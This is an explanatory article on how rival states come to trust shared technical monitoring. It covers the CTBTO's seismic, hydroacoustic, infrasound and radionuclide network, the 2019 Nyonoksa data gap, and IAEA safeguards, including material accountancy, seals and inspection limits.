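# Technical monitoring networks that rival states trust

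## What shared monitoring is and what it means for a rival to accept the data

Shared monitoring is an arrangement in which states that distrust one another let a common body collect technical data about their conduct, and use those data as evidence. The two best-known examples come from nuclear arms control. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of stations that detect signs of nuclear explosions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors into nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium to weapons. The United States, Russia, China, Iran and Israel all belong to the IAEA and have signed the test-ban treaty, even though Iran and Israel fought a twelve-day war in June 2025.

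### Why rivals want common facts

A government that suspects a rival of breaking a promise can check using its own satellites, sensors and intelligence, which arms controllers call national technical means. It needs nobody's permission and decides where to look. Convincing others is harder. Publishing a satellite image shows the rival what the satellite can see, and therefore what to hide next time, so governments often publish a conclusion but withhold the evidence. The accused state has no reason to believe its accuser. A neutral government is not much better placed, because it cannot redo the analysis and knows that the accuser has a stake in the answer.

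Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of conducting nuclear tests, which both deny, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. Without data that all three accept, the dispute can go on indefinitely. Chatham House's *The IAEA and Iran reached an agreement on inspections* (2025) describes the same problem in Iran. After Iran barred the IAEA's inspectors, each country had to rely on its own intelligence estimates, which left "no commonly agreed facts from which a negotiation could start".

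A shared monitoring system lets a rival check a state's claims instead of taking them on trust. It also helps an innocent state, which otherwise has no good way to clear itself. In a resolution on Iran's nuclear programme, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), governments affirmed that IAEA inspections "promote greater confidence among States" by assuring them that others keep their agreements. The resolution describes the purpose of inspections but is not evidence that they increase confidence.

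Shared monitoring does not replace national means, and the negotiators of the 1996 test-ban treaty did not intend it to. Article IV, as reproduced in the Centre for International Law's unofficial copy, *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (1996), allows any party to use information from its national technical means, within international law, and bars other parties from interfering with those means. A party may request an inspection of a suspicious site based on the common network's data, "relevant technical information" from its own means, or both. The word "technical" appears to exclude informants' reports.

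A state can also bring its own instruments into the shared system. If the state pays, the treaty organisation's staff certify that a national station meets the common standard and arrange for its data to be authenticated, which proves that the data came from that instrument and that nobody altered them. If the organisation's 51-state Executive Council finds a request for inspection frivolous or abusive, it can bill the requesting state for the preparations, suspend its right to request further inspections, or suspend its right to sit on the Council.

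All parties have an equal right of verification, whatever their technical and financial capabilities. This matters most to the many governments that own no satellites and would otherwise have to rely on others' claims.

### The test-ban treaty and its network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. It is thirty years old but cannot enter into force until 44 listed states ratify it, all of which took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors. Nine of those ratifications are missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023.

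Nearly all states have joined the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. In February 2026 the CTBTO (2026) counted 187 signatories and 178 ratifications. Tonga signed and ratified in July, raising the totals to 188 and 179, but its ratification was not one of those the treaty still needs to enter into force.

The body in Vienna is therefore formally a preparatory commission, though it is usually called the CTBTO. It can build and run the monitoring network, but until the treaty enters into force, it cannot send inspectors to a suspected test site. Until then, states also cannot use the treaty's formal procedure for demanding an explanation from another state within 48 hours.

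That network is the International Monitoring System (IMS). When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories, 337 facilities in all, according to CTBTO's *Overview of the verification regime*. The stations record shockwaves in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. By February 2026 the CTBTO had certified 307 of the 337 facilities, or 91 per cent. That autumn its head, Robert Floyd, said only that the share was more than 90 per cent, in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, an interview with Chernenko for the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

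The stations feed the International Data Centre (IDC), the CTBTO office in Vienna that processes the data and passes them to member states in raw and analysed form. Floyd told Chernenko that the network can detect an explosion equal to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth, about a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb. The original design goal was 1,000 tonnes. The treaty also bans explosions below 500 tonnes, but a lack of detections does not prove that none took place. Floyd expects the detection threshold to fall further but said that it would never get near zero.

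### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and who accepts inspection

The IAEA's inspections rest mainly on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), a bargain between unequal parties. States without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA check. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) to pursue disarmament. The measures the IAEA uses to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons are called safeguards.

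How much a state must open depends on which side of the bargain it stands:

- States without nuclear weapons that belong to the NPT must conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all their nuclear material.
- The five nuclear-weapon states make voluntary offers, under which the IAEA may apply safeguards at civilian facilities that they themselves put forward.
- India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT. They accept safeguards on particular facilities and materials only.

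At the end of June 2025 the IAEA had safeguards agreements in force with 191 states. Of these, 144 also had an additional protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can look for undeclared activities. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* lists four non-nuclear states that had no comprehensive agreement at the end of 2024: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea, Somalia and South Sudan. South Sudan is not a party to the NPT, so only the other three were required to have one.

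The membership figures make the system look somewhat stronger than it is. Energy Jobline (2025) reprinted the IAEA's summary of its 2024 results. For 31 states with a comprehensive agreement and no additional protocol, the agency could conclude only that declared material stayed in peaceful use. It reached the same conclusion for another 61 states because it was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. The IAEA draws no conclusions for 15 states that still have an outdated version of a protocol for countries with very little nuclear material.

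The two regimes also differ in which countries they monitor. Under the CTBT, the great powers would monitor one another on equal terms. IAEA safeguards mostly give the great powers shared facts about third countries, and they impose much lighter requirements on the United States, Russia and China than on Japan or Brazil. The three countries' acceptance of IAEA findings about others is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that they would accept similar findings about themselves.

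### Monitoring from outside and from inside

The CTBTO detects nuclear tests mostly from outside the suspected state. An underground explosion sends waves through rock, and stations in other countries record them. North Korea has never signed the treaty, yet the network detected every nuclear test the country declared, and member states had the time, place, depth and magnitude within two hours. Many stations are on the territory of nuclear powers (Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities). Losing one of them would reduce the network's sensitivity somewhat, but no single host can shut the network down.

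A store of enriched uranium sends out no wave that a neighbour could record, so the IAEA has to go inside to check it, and it needs the government's consent. Once there, its inspectors can measure and seal individual containers, which gives far more detail than any distant station can. But a government can refuse entry. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that, as of the agency's November board meeting, Iran had still not let inspectors into the nuclear sites that the United States and Israel bombed in June 2025.

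Monitoring from outside a state misses small events and often cannot establish the cause of those it records. A state can end monitoring from inside its territory all at once. That state may be the one with the most to hide, or it may have come to distrust the inspectors, and outsiders find it hard to tell which. The CTBT's drafters wanted both methods, so the treaty adds on-site inspections to the network, but the inspections do not yet exist.

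### Four things a rival may accept or reject

A state's trust in monitoring data involves at least four separate judgments: whether the reading is genuine, whether the analysis is sound, whether anyone has identified the cause, and whether a penalty is warranted. A state can say yes to some and no to others, and what a network's designer can do about a "no" depends on which judgment is in dispute.

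In an invented example, two rivals, Ardenia and Borovia, both belong to a test-ban treaty like the real one. Stations in several countries record a magnitude 4.3 tremor under a mountain range in Borovia, near an old test site. Ardenia says Borovia has set off a nuclear device.

To accept the data, a rival must believe that the reading is genuine. Suppose the station that recorded the clearest signal of a tremor in a mountain range is in Ardenia and run by Ardenian technicians, and Borovia says they made the signal up. The suspicion is reasonable, because under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty the host state (the state where the station stands) owns and operates the station. The treaty's Protocol, in the booklet published by the CTBTO (2023), obliges hosts to meet agreed security and authentication requirements and to give the organisation's staff access to check equipment and communication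 links. Records from other stations also help. If a dozen instruments in uninvolved countries recorded the same tremor, each when a wave from that mountain range should have arrived, Borovia would have to claim that the people running all those stations had conspired to fake it.

**Is the analysis sound?** Borovia now accepts every recording but disputes the analysts' conclusion that the tremor was one kilometre deep. Its seismologists say that the analysts misjudged how fast waves travel through the local rock, and that the true depth is fifteen kilometres, far below where anyone could bury a bomb. Calculation can narrow this dispute if Borovia has the same material as the analysts. The real treaty requires the organisation to give all parties both the raw and the processed data, and to share its processing techniques with any party that asks. Borovia's national data centre, the office through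 which a member state receives and studies the network's data, can then run the calculation itself, as can those of twenty other countries. They may not fully agree on the depth, but a range of half a kilometre to three kilometres would be enough to rule out fifteen.

**Has anyone identified the cause?** Suppose Borovia concedes a shallow explosion but says a mining company set off several hundred tonnes of conventional explosive. Seismic recordings cannot settle this, because chemical and nuclear blasts of the same size shake the ground in much the same way. Borovia's story would be more credible if it had announced the blast beforehand, as the CTBTO asks its members to do voluntarily for chemical explosions of 300 tonnes or more. Radioactive gas drifting over a border might refute the story, but a well-sealed test may leak too little to detect. The remaining option is to inspect the site.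 Under the real treaty, at least 30 of the Executive Council's 51 members must vote for an inspection within 96 hours of the request. The inspectors then report facts, and the Council decides whether those facts amount to a violation. Because the Council consists of governments, that decision is political, however good the seismometers are.

A government can accept the data and still disagree that a penalty is warranted. Suppose inspectors find fission products, and even Borovia's closest ally admits that the explosion was nuclear. The ally may still vote against sanctions because it buys Borovian gas or thinks that isolating Borovia will bring on a second test. The real treaty lets the conference of all parties suspend an offender's rights, recommend collective measures to its members, and take the matter to the United Nations, which the Executive Council can also do in urgent cases. None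 of these steps forces an unwilling government to act. A designer should not count the ally's vote as a failure of the monitoring, because the monitoring's only job was to get the ally to stop denying the test.

The same four questions apply to a nuclear plant. If the books show fifty kilograms of uranium and inspectors find forty-eight, someone must ask whether the scale can be trusted, whether the gap exceeds normal measurement error, whether the missing uranium is stuck in the pipes or has been taken away, and what to do about it. The questions may be answered out of order. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, but two months later the agency reported only that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

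Russia shows how much the four can differ. In 2023 it withdrew its ratification of the CTBT to match the United States, which was a political rejection. Floyd told Chernenko that Russia still operates the stations on its territory and sends their data to Vienna, though he has an interest in saying so because he heads the body that depends on those stations. Keeping the stations running also does not require a state to accept a finding against itself.

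## Designing a detection network together with rivals

Soviet and American scientists began designing the network together in the 1970s, some twenty years before there was a treaty to verify. This helps explain why Russia still runs its stations even though it has withdrawn its ratification of the treaty.

### Twenty years of rehearsal

In September 1957 the United States set off Rainier, a 1.7-kiloton bomb in Nevada, in the first nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products underground. With no fallout to sample, other countries could detect such a test only by its seismic waves. The US Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, announced that the waves had reached instruments no more than 400 kilometres away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on one recording in Alaska. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) explains that this figure was also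 doubtful, because the recording held many other signals of about the same size within 24 hours.

Experts met in Geneva the next year to work out what a monitoring system could do. The British delegation proposed 160 to 170 control posts on land, which were never built. The posts would have identified nine in ten earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, and inspectors would have had to investigate the rest. Soviet experts expected about 20 such cases a year and American experts about 100. The difference mattered a great deal to the Soviet government, which did not want foreign inspectors.

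Two young Swedish defence researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded after another expert meeting in 1973 that occasional meetings would never produce a monitoring system. They wanted a standing group with a political mandate. On 22 July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva created one, the Ad Hoc Group of Scientific Experts, made up mostly of seismologists. It was to specify a world network of seismic stations, the links to carry their data, and centres to locate and identify the events they recorded. The network was to use stations that states already had or planned. The group's work did not require governments to say whether they wanted a test ban.

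The Soviet Union and nearly all its allies missed the first session but had joined by the following summer. Two Swedes chaired the Group in turn, and a Norwegian, Frode Ringdal, was its scientific secretary for all twenty years.

At first the members planned to exchange mainly Level I data. An analyst at each station read the seismograms by eye, noted when each wave arrived and how large it was, and sent the figures by telex over the links that weather services used. Level II data were the recorded waveforms, which a station would send only on request. A government that receives Level I data has to trust the other side's analyst, who may have left something out. With the waveform it can do the reading itself and needs to trust only the instrument. Both secrecy and slow communications stood in the way of exchanging waveforms, as a telex line of the 1970s carried about 80 bits a second. In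 August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data.

The Group ran three global trials:

- In 1984 stations exchanged Level I data, mostly over the weather links.
- In 1991 they added waveforms. Experimental data centres in Moscow, Stockholm, Canberra and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results, so neither bloc depended on the other's computers.
- From January 1995 to February 2000 a single prototype centre in Arlington collected data from over 200 facilities. More than 50 countries took part, some of them by sending scientists to work there. The centre's bulletins listed 99,212 events, and its software went to Vienna in stages until early 2002.

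The trials dealt mainly with natural earthquakes. This made it easy for governments to join, because data on natural earthquakes could not implicate any of them, but it also meant that no government had to accept evidence against itself.

Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna write in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the trials formed the basis of the treaty's monitoring system and that the negotiators drew heavily on the Group's work. All three worked at NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, and two of them sat in the Group, as Console did, so the participants are largely judging their own work. The dates suggest that the Group had a more modest influence. It met for almost eighteen years before treaty negotiations began in 1994, and once governments wanted a ban, they had a text in about two years. The scientists could not make governments want a ban, but they could have a prototype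 running while the diplomats were still arguing over the text.

The first station the CTBTO certified, in 2000, was in Norway. The United States had paid for it under a 1968 agreement and had chosen Norway because its rock was good for recording Soviet nuclear tests.

### Instruments at the test sites

The Group's work relied on stations far from any explosion, but a private agreement put instruments much closer. On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up three seismic stations around the main nuclear test site in each country. By late summer American scientists were operating seismometers at three places around the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, according to NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986). The permanent stations were to have instruments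 in boreholes about 90 metres deep, able to detect explosions as small as a few tonnes on the site.

At first there were no nuclear tests to record because the Soviet Union had suspended its testing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* reported that July.

The American half of the bargain went worse. The Reagan administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the proposed sites for their side's stations around the Nevada test site only if they also agreed to watch an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, an American method of measuring an explosion's size. They did not accept, so they could not see the sites. NRDC said it could build the stations without the Soviet seismologists.

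Amramina and Pilipenko, two Russian geophysicists who wrote a history of the project in 2018, credit it with getting stalled test-ban talks moving. They argue that it showed both governments that mutual monitoring worked and helped clear the Soviet Union of American charges that its tests had exceeded an agreed limit. The project also had some effect in Washington. NRDC reported that its briefings contributed to an August 1986 House vote to stop funding all but the smallest tests for a year, though Congress later dropped the measure. But NRDC wanted a test ban and had set up the project to show that verification was no obstacle to one, so its account of its own influence needs some discounting.

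The two governments' next step was closer to the administration's agenda than to NRDC's. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons, but neither side had ratified it. American presidents had argued that distant instruments could not show for certain whether a Soviet test was over the limit. CORRTEX measures an explosion from very close. Technicians lower a cable into a hole beside the bomb, the shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and they calculate the explosion's size from how fast the cable is crushed. The testing state therefore has to let its rival's technicians work within metres of a live nuclear device.

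In December 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to hold a Joint Verification Experiment. The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviet Union was to do the same at Semipalatinsk in September. Both teams were to be present at each test with their own equipment, and each side could use the measuring technique it had proposed. In a statement that day, President Reagan said the American purpose was to give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept CORRTEX as routine (Reagan Library, 1988). The Soviet hosts let the Americans fly their own drilling rig to Semipalatinsk on military transports so that the hole would meet American specifications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*.

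The comparison made it possible to agree on verification rules, and the treaty was in force by 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. This is good evidence that a state will accept a rival's instrument after running it beside its own on an explosion both can see, but it is little evidence about detecting hidden tests. A state would not let a rival drill near a secret explosion, so a comprehensive ban needed sensors that work from far away.

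### What each of the four technologies senses

The test-ban treaty lists every facility in the International Monitoring System by location. The Group had designed only the seismic part. The negotiators added three more technologies on the same pattern, because a test can take place underground, underwater or in the air. The numbers below come from CTBTO's *The International Monitoring System*.

| Technology | What it senses | Facilities | Most useful for a test |
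|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | Shock waves in the ground | 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations | Underground |
| Hydroacoustic | Sound waves in the ocean | 11 stations | Underwater |
| Infrasound | Sound in the air, too low for people to hear | 60 stations | In the atmosphere |
| Radionuclide | Radioactive particles, and at some stations gases | 80 stations and 16 laboratories | In the atmosphere, or anywhere that leaks into it |

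Seismic stations make up more than half of the network because a state that wants to hide a test will most likely conduct it underground. An explosion in the air would produce unmistakable infrasound and a great deal of radioactivity, and one at sea would be loud in the water. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012) describe the roles of the seismic stations in *CTBTO*, a technical chapter written mostly by the organisation's own staff. Primary stations send data to Vienna continuously. Once their data give a rough location, the International Data Centre requests the matching segments of recordings from auxiliary stations within about 3,300 kilometres and uses them to refine it. Thirty of the 50 primary stations are arrays, groups of seismometers spread over several kilometres or more, whose combined signals make weak waves easier to detect above the background noise.

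Eleven stations can cover the oceans because sound travels very far in a deep layer of water called the SOFAR channel. Six stations have underwater microphones moored in that layer. The other five are ordinary seismometers on steep islands, which detect the tremor the sound makes when it strikes the island. The island stations work less well but cost much less, and the negotiators settled for a mixture.

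An infrasound station has at least four sensitive barometers, usually one to three kilometres apart. The order in which a wave reaches them shows the direction it came from. Pipes around each barometer average out wind noise that would otherwise hide the signal.

Unlike these three technologies, a radionuclide station can prove that an explosion was nuclear, because it collects radioactive material from the explosion. It draws at least 12,000 cubic metres of air a day through a filter, and a detector measures the gamma rays the filter gives off. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays of characteristic energies, so the measurement shows which isotopes are present.

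Some of those isotopes form only when atoms split. Reactors split atoms too, so the analysts also compare the amounts of different isotopes. The proportions differ because a bomb produces its isotopes in an instant, while a reactor builds them up over months, during which the short-lived ones decay.

The treaty network will also measure xenon at 40 of the 80 stations, because a buried test may release no particles. Xenon is a gas that reacts with almost nothing, so it can seep up through cracks in rock, and rain does not wash it out of the air. The detectors measure four radioactive forms of xenon. Hospitals and power plants release some of the same forms, and here too the analysts rely on the proportions to tell the sources apart.

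Radioactive particles take much longer to provide evidence than seismic waves do. A primary seismic station has to deliver its data within five minutes. A particle station has 72 hours in all to collect particles for a day, wait up to another day for short-lived natural radioactivity to fade, measure the remaining radioactivity for at least 20 hours, and report. The wind must first carry the particles to the station. The designers aimed for a 90 per cent chance of detecting a one-kiloton explosion within about two weeks if it took place in the atmosphere or vented from below the surface.

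### One reading on its way to Vienna

The designers had to assume that the people in charge of a station might want to tamper with it. Take a primary seismic station as the ground begins to shake:

1. A seismometer in a borehole or a closed vault turns the movement into an electrical signal. A recorder converts this into numbers, at least 40 a second for most stations, and stamps them with a time accurate to a hundredth of a second.
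2. Sensors on the vault or borehole register whether the lid or door is open. The station sends this along with the data, together with the state of its clock.
3. A device at the station signs the data. It holds a secret number, the private key, and uses it to compute a short code from the data. Changing a single digit of the data afterwards makes the code wrong. The device resists tampering and reports any attempt to get at the key.
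4. The signed data go to Vienna, in many cases through a small satellite dish at the station. If the link fails, the station has to be able to store at least seven days of data. When it comes back, the newest data go first.
5. In Vienna a computer checks the code with a matching public key. If the check succeeds, the data are authentic.

Many governments want to check the network's data, so public-key signatures suit it better than a secret key shared by sender and checker. Anyone who can check a message with a shared key can also forge one, so if 180 governments held the key, a signature would not prove who sent the data. With public-key signatures, the sender signs with a private key, and the CTBTO can give everyone a public key that can only check signatures. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a 1996 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, an American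 nuclear weapons laboratory, recommended this method for shared monitoring. Draelos's *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations* called for stations to sign their data, the CTBTO in Vienna to sign its commands, and stations to have tamper protection on their sensors and short-term data storage. The network has all of these.

The alarms need interpretation. Harris's *Station state-of-health monitoring with the Geophysical Monitoring System (GMS)* shows a display on which one seismic channel has a high share of "Vault Door Opened" warnings. A technician at work, a faulty switch and a saboteur would all set off that warning. Someone has to ask the host what happened, even though the host may be the suspect.

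### What the host can falsify

Once the CTBTO has certified a station, a local institution operates it under contract, as NORSAR does for all six stations in Norway. This leaves the monitored country in charge of the instrument, but using foreign crews would probably have failed. The Group had to build its network out of national observatories, which already had their own staff. Foreign crews would also have given every host an easy way to obstruct monitoring, as the 1986 quarrel over Soviet visas showed. A government that will not admit foreign seismologists for a site visit is unlikely to let them live beside a station for decades.

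The signature stops a host from editing data after the device has signed them, but it does not show that what reached the sensor was real. A host could set off a small charge beside a seismometer. At radionuclide stations where a person changes the filter every day, an operator could substitute a clean one. In both cases, the device would accurately measure the faked input and sign the result.

The network relies mainly on the overlap between stations to guard against tampering, since a host can falsify only its own records. Sensors inside a radionuclide station also report the air flow, the filter's position and the state of the shielding, and laboratories elsewhere can measure a filter again.

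Overlap between stations protects radionuclide data much less than seismic data. Seismic waves spread in every direction and cross the world in minutes, but a radioactive cloud drifts with the wind, thins out, and may pass over only one or two stations before it is too weak to measure. If those stations belong to the state that caused it, there may be no independent record. Neither signing the data nor overlapping coverage can make a host state send its data.

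### The silence after Nyonoksa

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military test site at Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the state nuclear corporation, and radiation rose in the nearby city of Severodvinsk. American researchers concluded that Russia had been testing a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Although the explosion was not a nuclear test, the radioactive cloud was drifting towards stations that detect debris from such tests.

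The two nearest radionuclide stations stopped sending data two days later, just before the particles were likely to reach them, according to The Moscow Times' *Some Russian Radiation Sensors Back Online After Rocket Explosion, Monitor Says* (2019). A log kept at the University of Vienna (2019) identifies them as Dubna and Kirov. Webb (2019), in *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns*, reported that by 13 August only two of Russia's seven radionuclide stations were sending data. Two more, Peleduy and Bilibino, were back by 20 August, both thousands of kilometres from the accident. On those figures, Dubna and Kirov had by then sent no data for ten days, while the technical rules allow a radionuclide station to be out of action for no more than seven days in a row.

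Russia told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues". Lassina Zerbo, then the organisation's head, praised the "excellent cooperation" of the Russian station operators. The praise may well have been deserved, since operators do not necessarily decide when data stop. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) reports a colleague's calculation that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to fail independently within days of one another. One fault in a shared network, which is roughly what Russia claimed, remains possible, but a decision in Moscow more easily explains both the timing and the number of stations. Anne Pellegrino, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told the German broadcaster DW that the stations had probably kept recording without passing on the results. Peleduy and Bilibino did send their missing data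 once they were back, which fits her account, but they were not the stations that mattered most.

The motive is less clear. Russia's own weather service later reported finding strontium, barium and lanthanum isotopes in Severodvinsk, which confirmed that atoms had split. Pollack suggested that Moscow wanted either to avoid embarrassment at home or to keep other states from working out the engine's design.

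Deputy Foreign Minister Sergei Ryabkov gave a different defence on 20 August. He said that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that weapons development was none of the CTBTO's business. His legal point has some force. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, seismic stations "shall provide data" to the International Data Centre, and the other networks have similar duties, but the organisation cannot enforce these rules against a signatory that stops its stations until the treaty enters into force. His argument about weapons is weaker. A station's readings cannot show what sort of accident produced a particle, and a station is of little use for catching a nuclear test if its host may switch it off whenever the source is embarrassing.

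The damage was limited because seismic stations abroad would still have recorded an underground explosion, but the missing radionuclide data might have been the only proof that it was nuclear. The lesson for designers of similar systems is to gather the evidence that settles disputes from stations the accused state cannot switch off, or at least to agree in advance what others may conclude when a station stops sending data.

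### Stations that have yet to join

China took much longer to connect its stations. It signed the treaty in 1996, but until 2013 none of its stations had a link to Vienna. Data began to arrive on 1 January 2014, a few months after Zerbo visited Beijing, according to the CTBTO's *Chinese monitoring stations now sending data* (2014). Zerbo urged other countries with "unresolved issues" over their stations to follow, but did not name them. The CTBTO certified the first Chinese station, at Lanzhou, in December 2016.

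According to the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, six of China's twelve facilities were certified in August 2026. Four auxiliary seismic stations were in place but uncertified, an infrasound station in Beijing was under construction, and a laboratory there was still only planned. The state-run Global Times (2025) reported that Zerbo's successor, Robert Floyd, went to China in October 2025 to present the certificate for the infrasound station at Kunming and to start certification of two of the seismic stations, in Xi'an and Shanghai. China still accounts for about a fifth of the facilities that the whole network lacks, and it has not yet concluded a facility agreement, the contract that sets out how a host and the CTBTO will run the stations together.

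## Measuring inside another state's nuclear plants

The IAEA has to take its measurements inside the plants of the state it is checking, which worries both sides. Inspectors fear faked readings, because the plant's staff control the lights, cranes and paperwork. Staff could fill a can with something of the same weight, swap a sample bottle or put a photograph in front of a camera. The host state fears that the instrument, or the person carrying it, is spying. Brazil screened the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant with panels, saying it had to protect its technology, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA for months over how much of the machinery inspectors could see. They settled on a partial view, together with measurements of the uranium going in and coming out. Iran worries about its military security. After Israel and the United States bombed its plants, the IAEA offered to discuss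 inspection methods that took Iran's security concerns into account (IAEA 2025).

Confidentiality rules and a state's right to refuse particular inspectors address some of the host's fear. The design of the instruments has to address the rest, which is difficult because a precaution that protects one side often creates a problem for the other. The host cannot tell what an inspector's instrument records if it cannot look inside, and the inspector cannot tell whether an instrument supplied by the host works.

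### How much missing material matters

A plant that handles tonnes of nuclear material cannot account for every gram, so the IAEA needs a figure for how much missing material is too much. It uses the significant quantity, roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive. For plutonium this is 8 kilograms. For highly enriched uranium it is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, compared with 0.7 per cent in natural uranium.

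A significant quantity is a fixed weight of uranium-235, so the weight of uranium needed for one depends on enrichment. *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (Kelly, 2026) gives the agency's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent before the conflict. At 60 per cent, one significant quantity takes about 42 kilograms of uranium, so the stock came to more than ten significant quantities.

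The figures allow for material lost in manufacture, but the agency's threshold of 8 kilograms of plutonium may still be too high. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki held about 6 kilograms, and researchers at the NRDC argued in the 1990s that a skilled designer could build a bomb with much less. If they were right, a plant could lose enough plutonium for a bomb without reaching the threshold.

A state with highly enriched uranium metal might need only weeks to make it into a weapon, so the agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which a state would first have to enrich further.

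### Declare, count, weigh, compare

The standard safeguards agreement makes accounting for nuclear material the main check and treats seals and cameras as supplements. The state declares what each plant holds, receives and ships. Inspectors then compare the building with the design the state submitted, count the containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and take samples.

Suppose that Borovia, the invented state from the earlier example, runs a plant that makes reactor fuel from plutonium. The numbers for one year might look like this:

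| | Measured plutonium | Measurement error (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 kg | 2.0 kg |
| Receipts | 1,200 kg | 3.0 kg |
| Shipments | 1,150 kg | 2.3 kg |
| Closing stock | 444 kg | 2.2 kg |

According to its records, the plant should hold 400 + 1,200 − 1,150 = 450 kilograms at the end of the year, but the count comes to 444. Safeguards staff call the 6-kilogram difference "material unaccounted for". It is three quarters of a significant quantity, which sounds alarming.

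Whether a 6-kilogram gap is alarming depends on the measurement errors. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined error is √(2.0² + 3.0² + 2.3² + 2.2²), or about 4.8 kilograms. An honest plant with that error would show a gap of 6 kilograms or more about one year in nine. Plutonium also sticks to pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, so an operator whose books balance exactly every year has probably been adjusting them.

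The inspectors therefore set a threshold above which they investigate a gap. If they accept a false alarm one year in twenty, that threshold is 7.9 kilograms. But if Borovia took 8 kilograms, the measured gap would exceed the threshold only about half the time. For the inspectors to catch the theft 95 per cent of the time with the same rate of false alarms, the plant would have to halve its combined error, to about 2.4 kilograms.

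If Borovia counted its stock every month, less material would pass through between counts, and the combined error would fall to about 2.9 kilograms. But a patient thief would then take only two thirds of a kilogram a month, and a threshold that gives a false alarm one month in twenty would give at least one false alarm in about half of all years.

The problem is worse at larger plants. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a design capacity of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. An error of 1 per cent on that is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Goodwill from Japan would not remove this limit on accountancy. The standard agreement still obliges the agency to state how much material is unaccounted for in each area of a plant, and how accurate that amount is.

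This arithmetic assumes that Borovia reports its figures honestly, so the inspectors also have to check them. Suppose the opening stock is in 200 cans of 2 kilograms each. Borovia could take 8 kilograms by emptying four cans and refilling them with something equally heavy. An inspector who picks cans at random has to measure 87 of them for a 90 per cent chance of including at least one of the four. If Borovia took 40 grams from every can instead, measuring any one can would be enough, but the instrument would have to detect a 2 per cent shortfall. Inspectors therefore make quick radiation measurements on many containers and send small samples from a few to a laboratory.

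Spent reactor fuel is too radioactive to handle this way. It glows blue under water, and inspectors can tell from the glow whether a bundle is real fuel and whether rods are missing from it. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes a robot that now checks the glow, which reduces staff radiation doses.

### Seals and cameras

Inspectors cannot recount everything at each visit, so they put seals on containers they have already measured. If a seal is intact, they can rely on the earlier measurement. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told reporters in June 2026 that the first goal of any visit to Iran would be to check whether the seals on previously inspected material were intact and whether any material was missing, according to Kelly.

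A seal is meant to show whether someone has opened a container, not to lock it. A wire runs through the container's hasp into a small metal cap. Anyone can cut the wire, but replacing the seal unnoticed is difficult because technicians scratch the inside of each cap and photograph the marks before use, then open the cap at the end and compare. Inspectors had to take the older type of seal back to Vienna, so any evidence of tampering came weeks later from a laboratory that the host did not control. They can check the newer type on the spot, with the host's staff watching.

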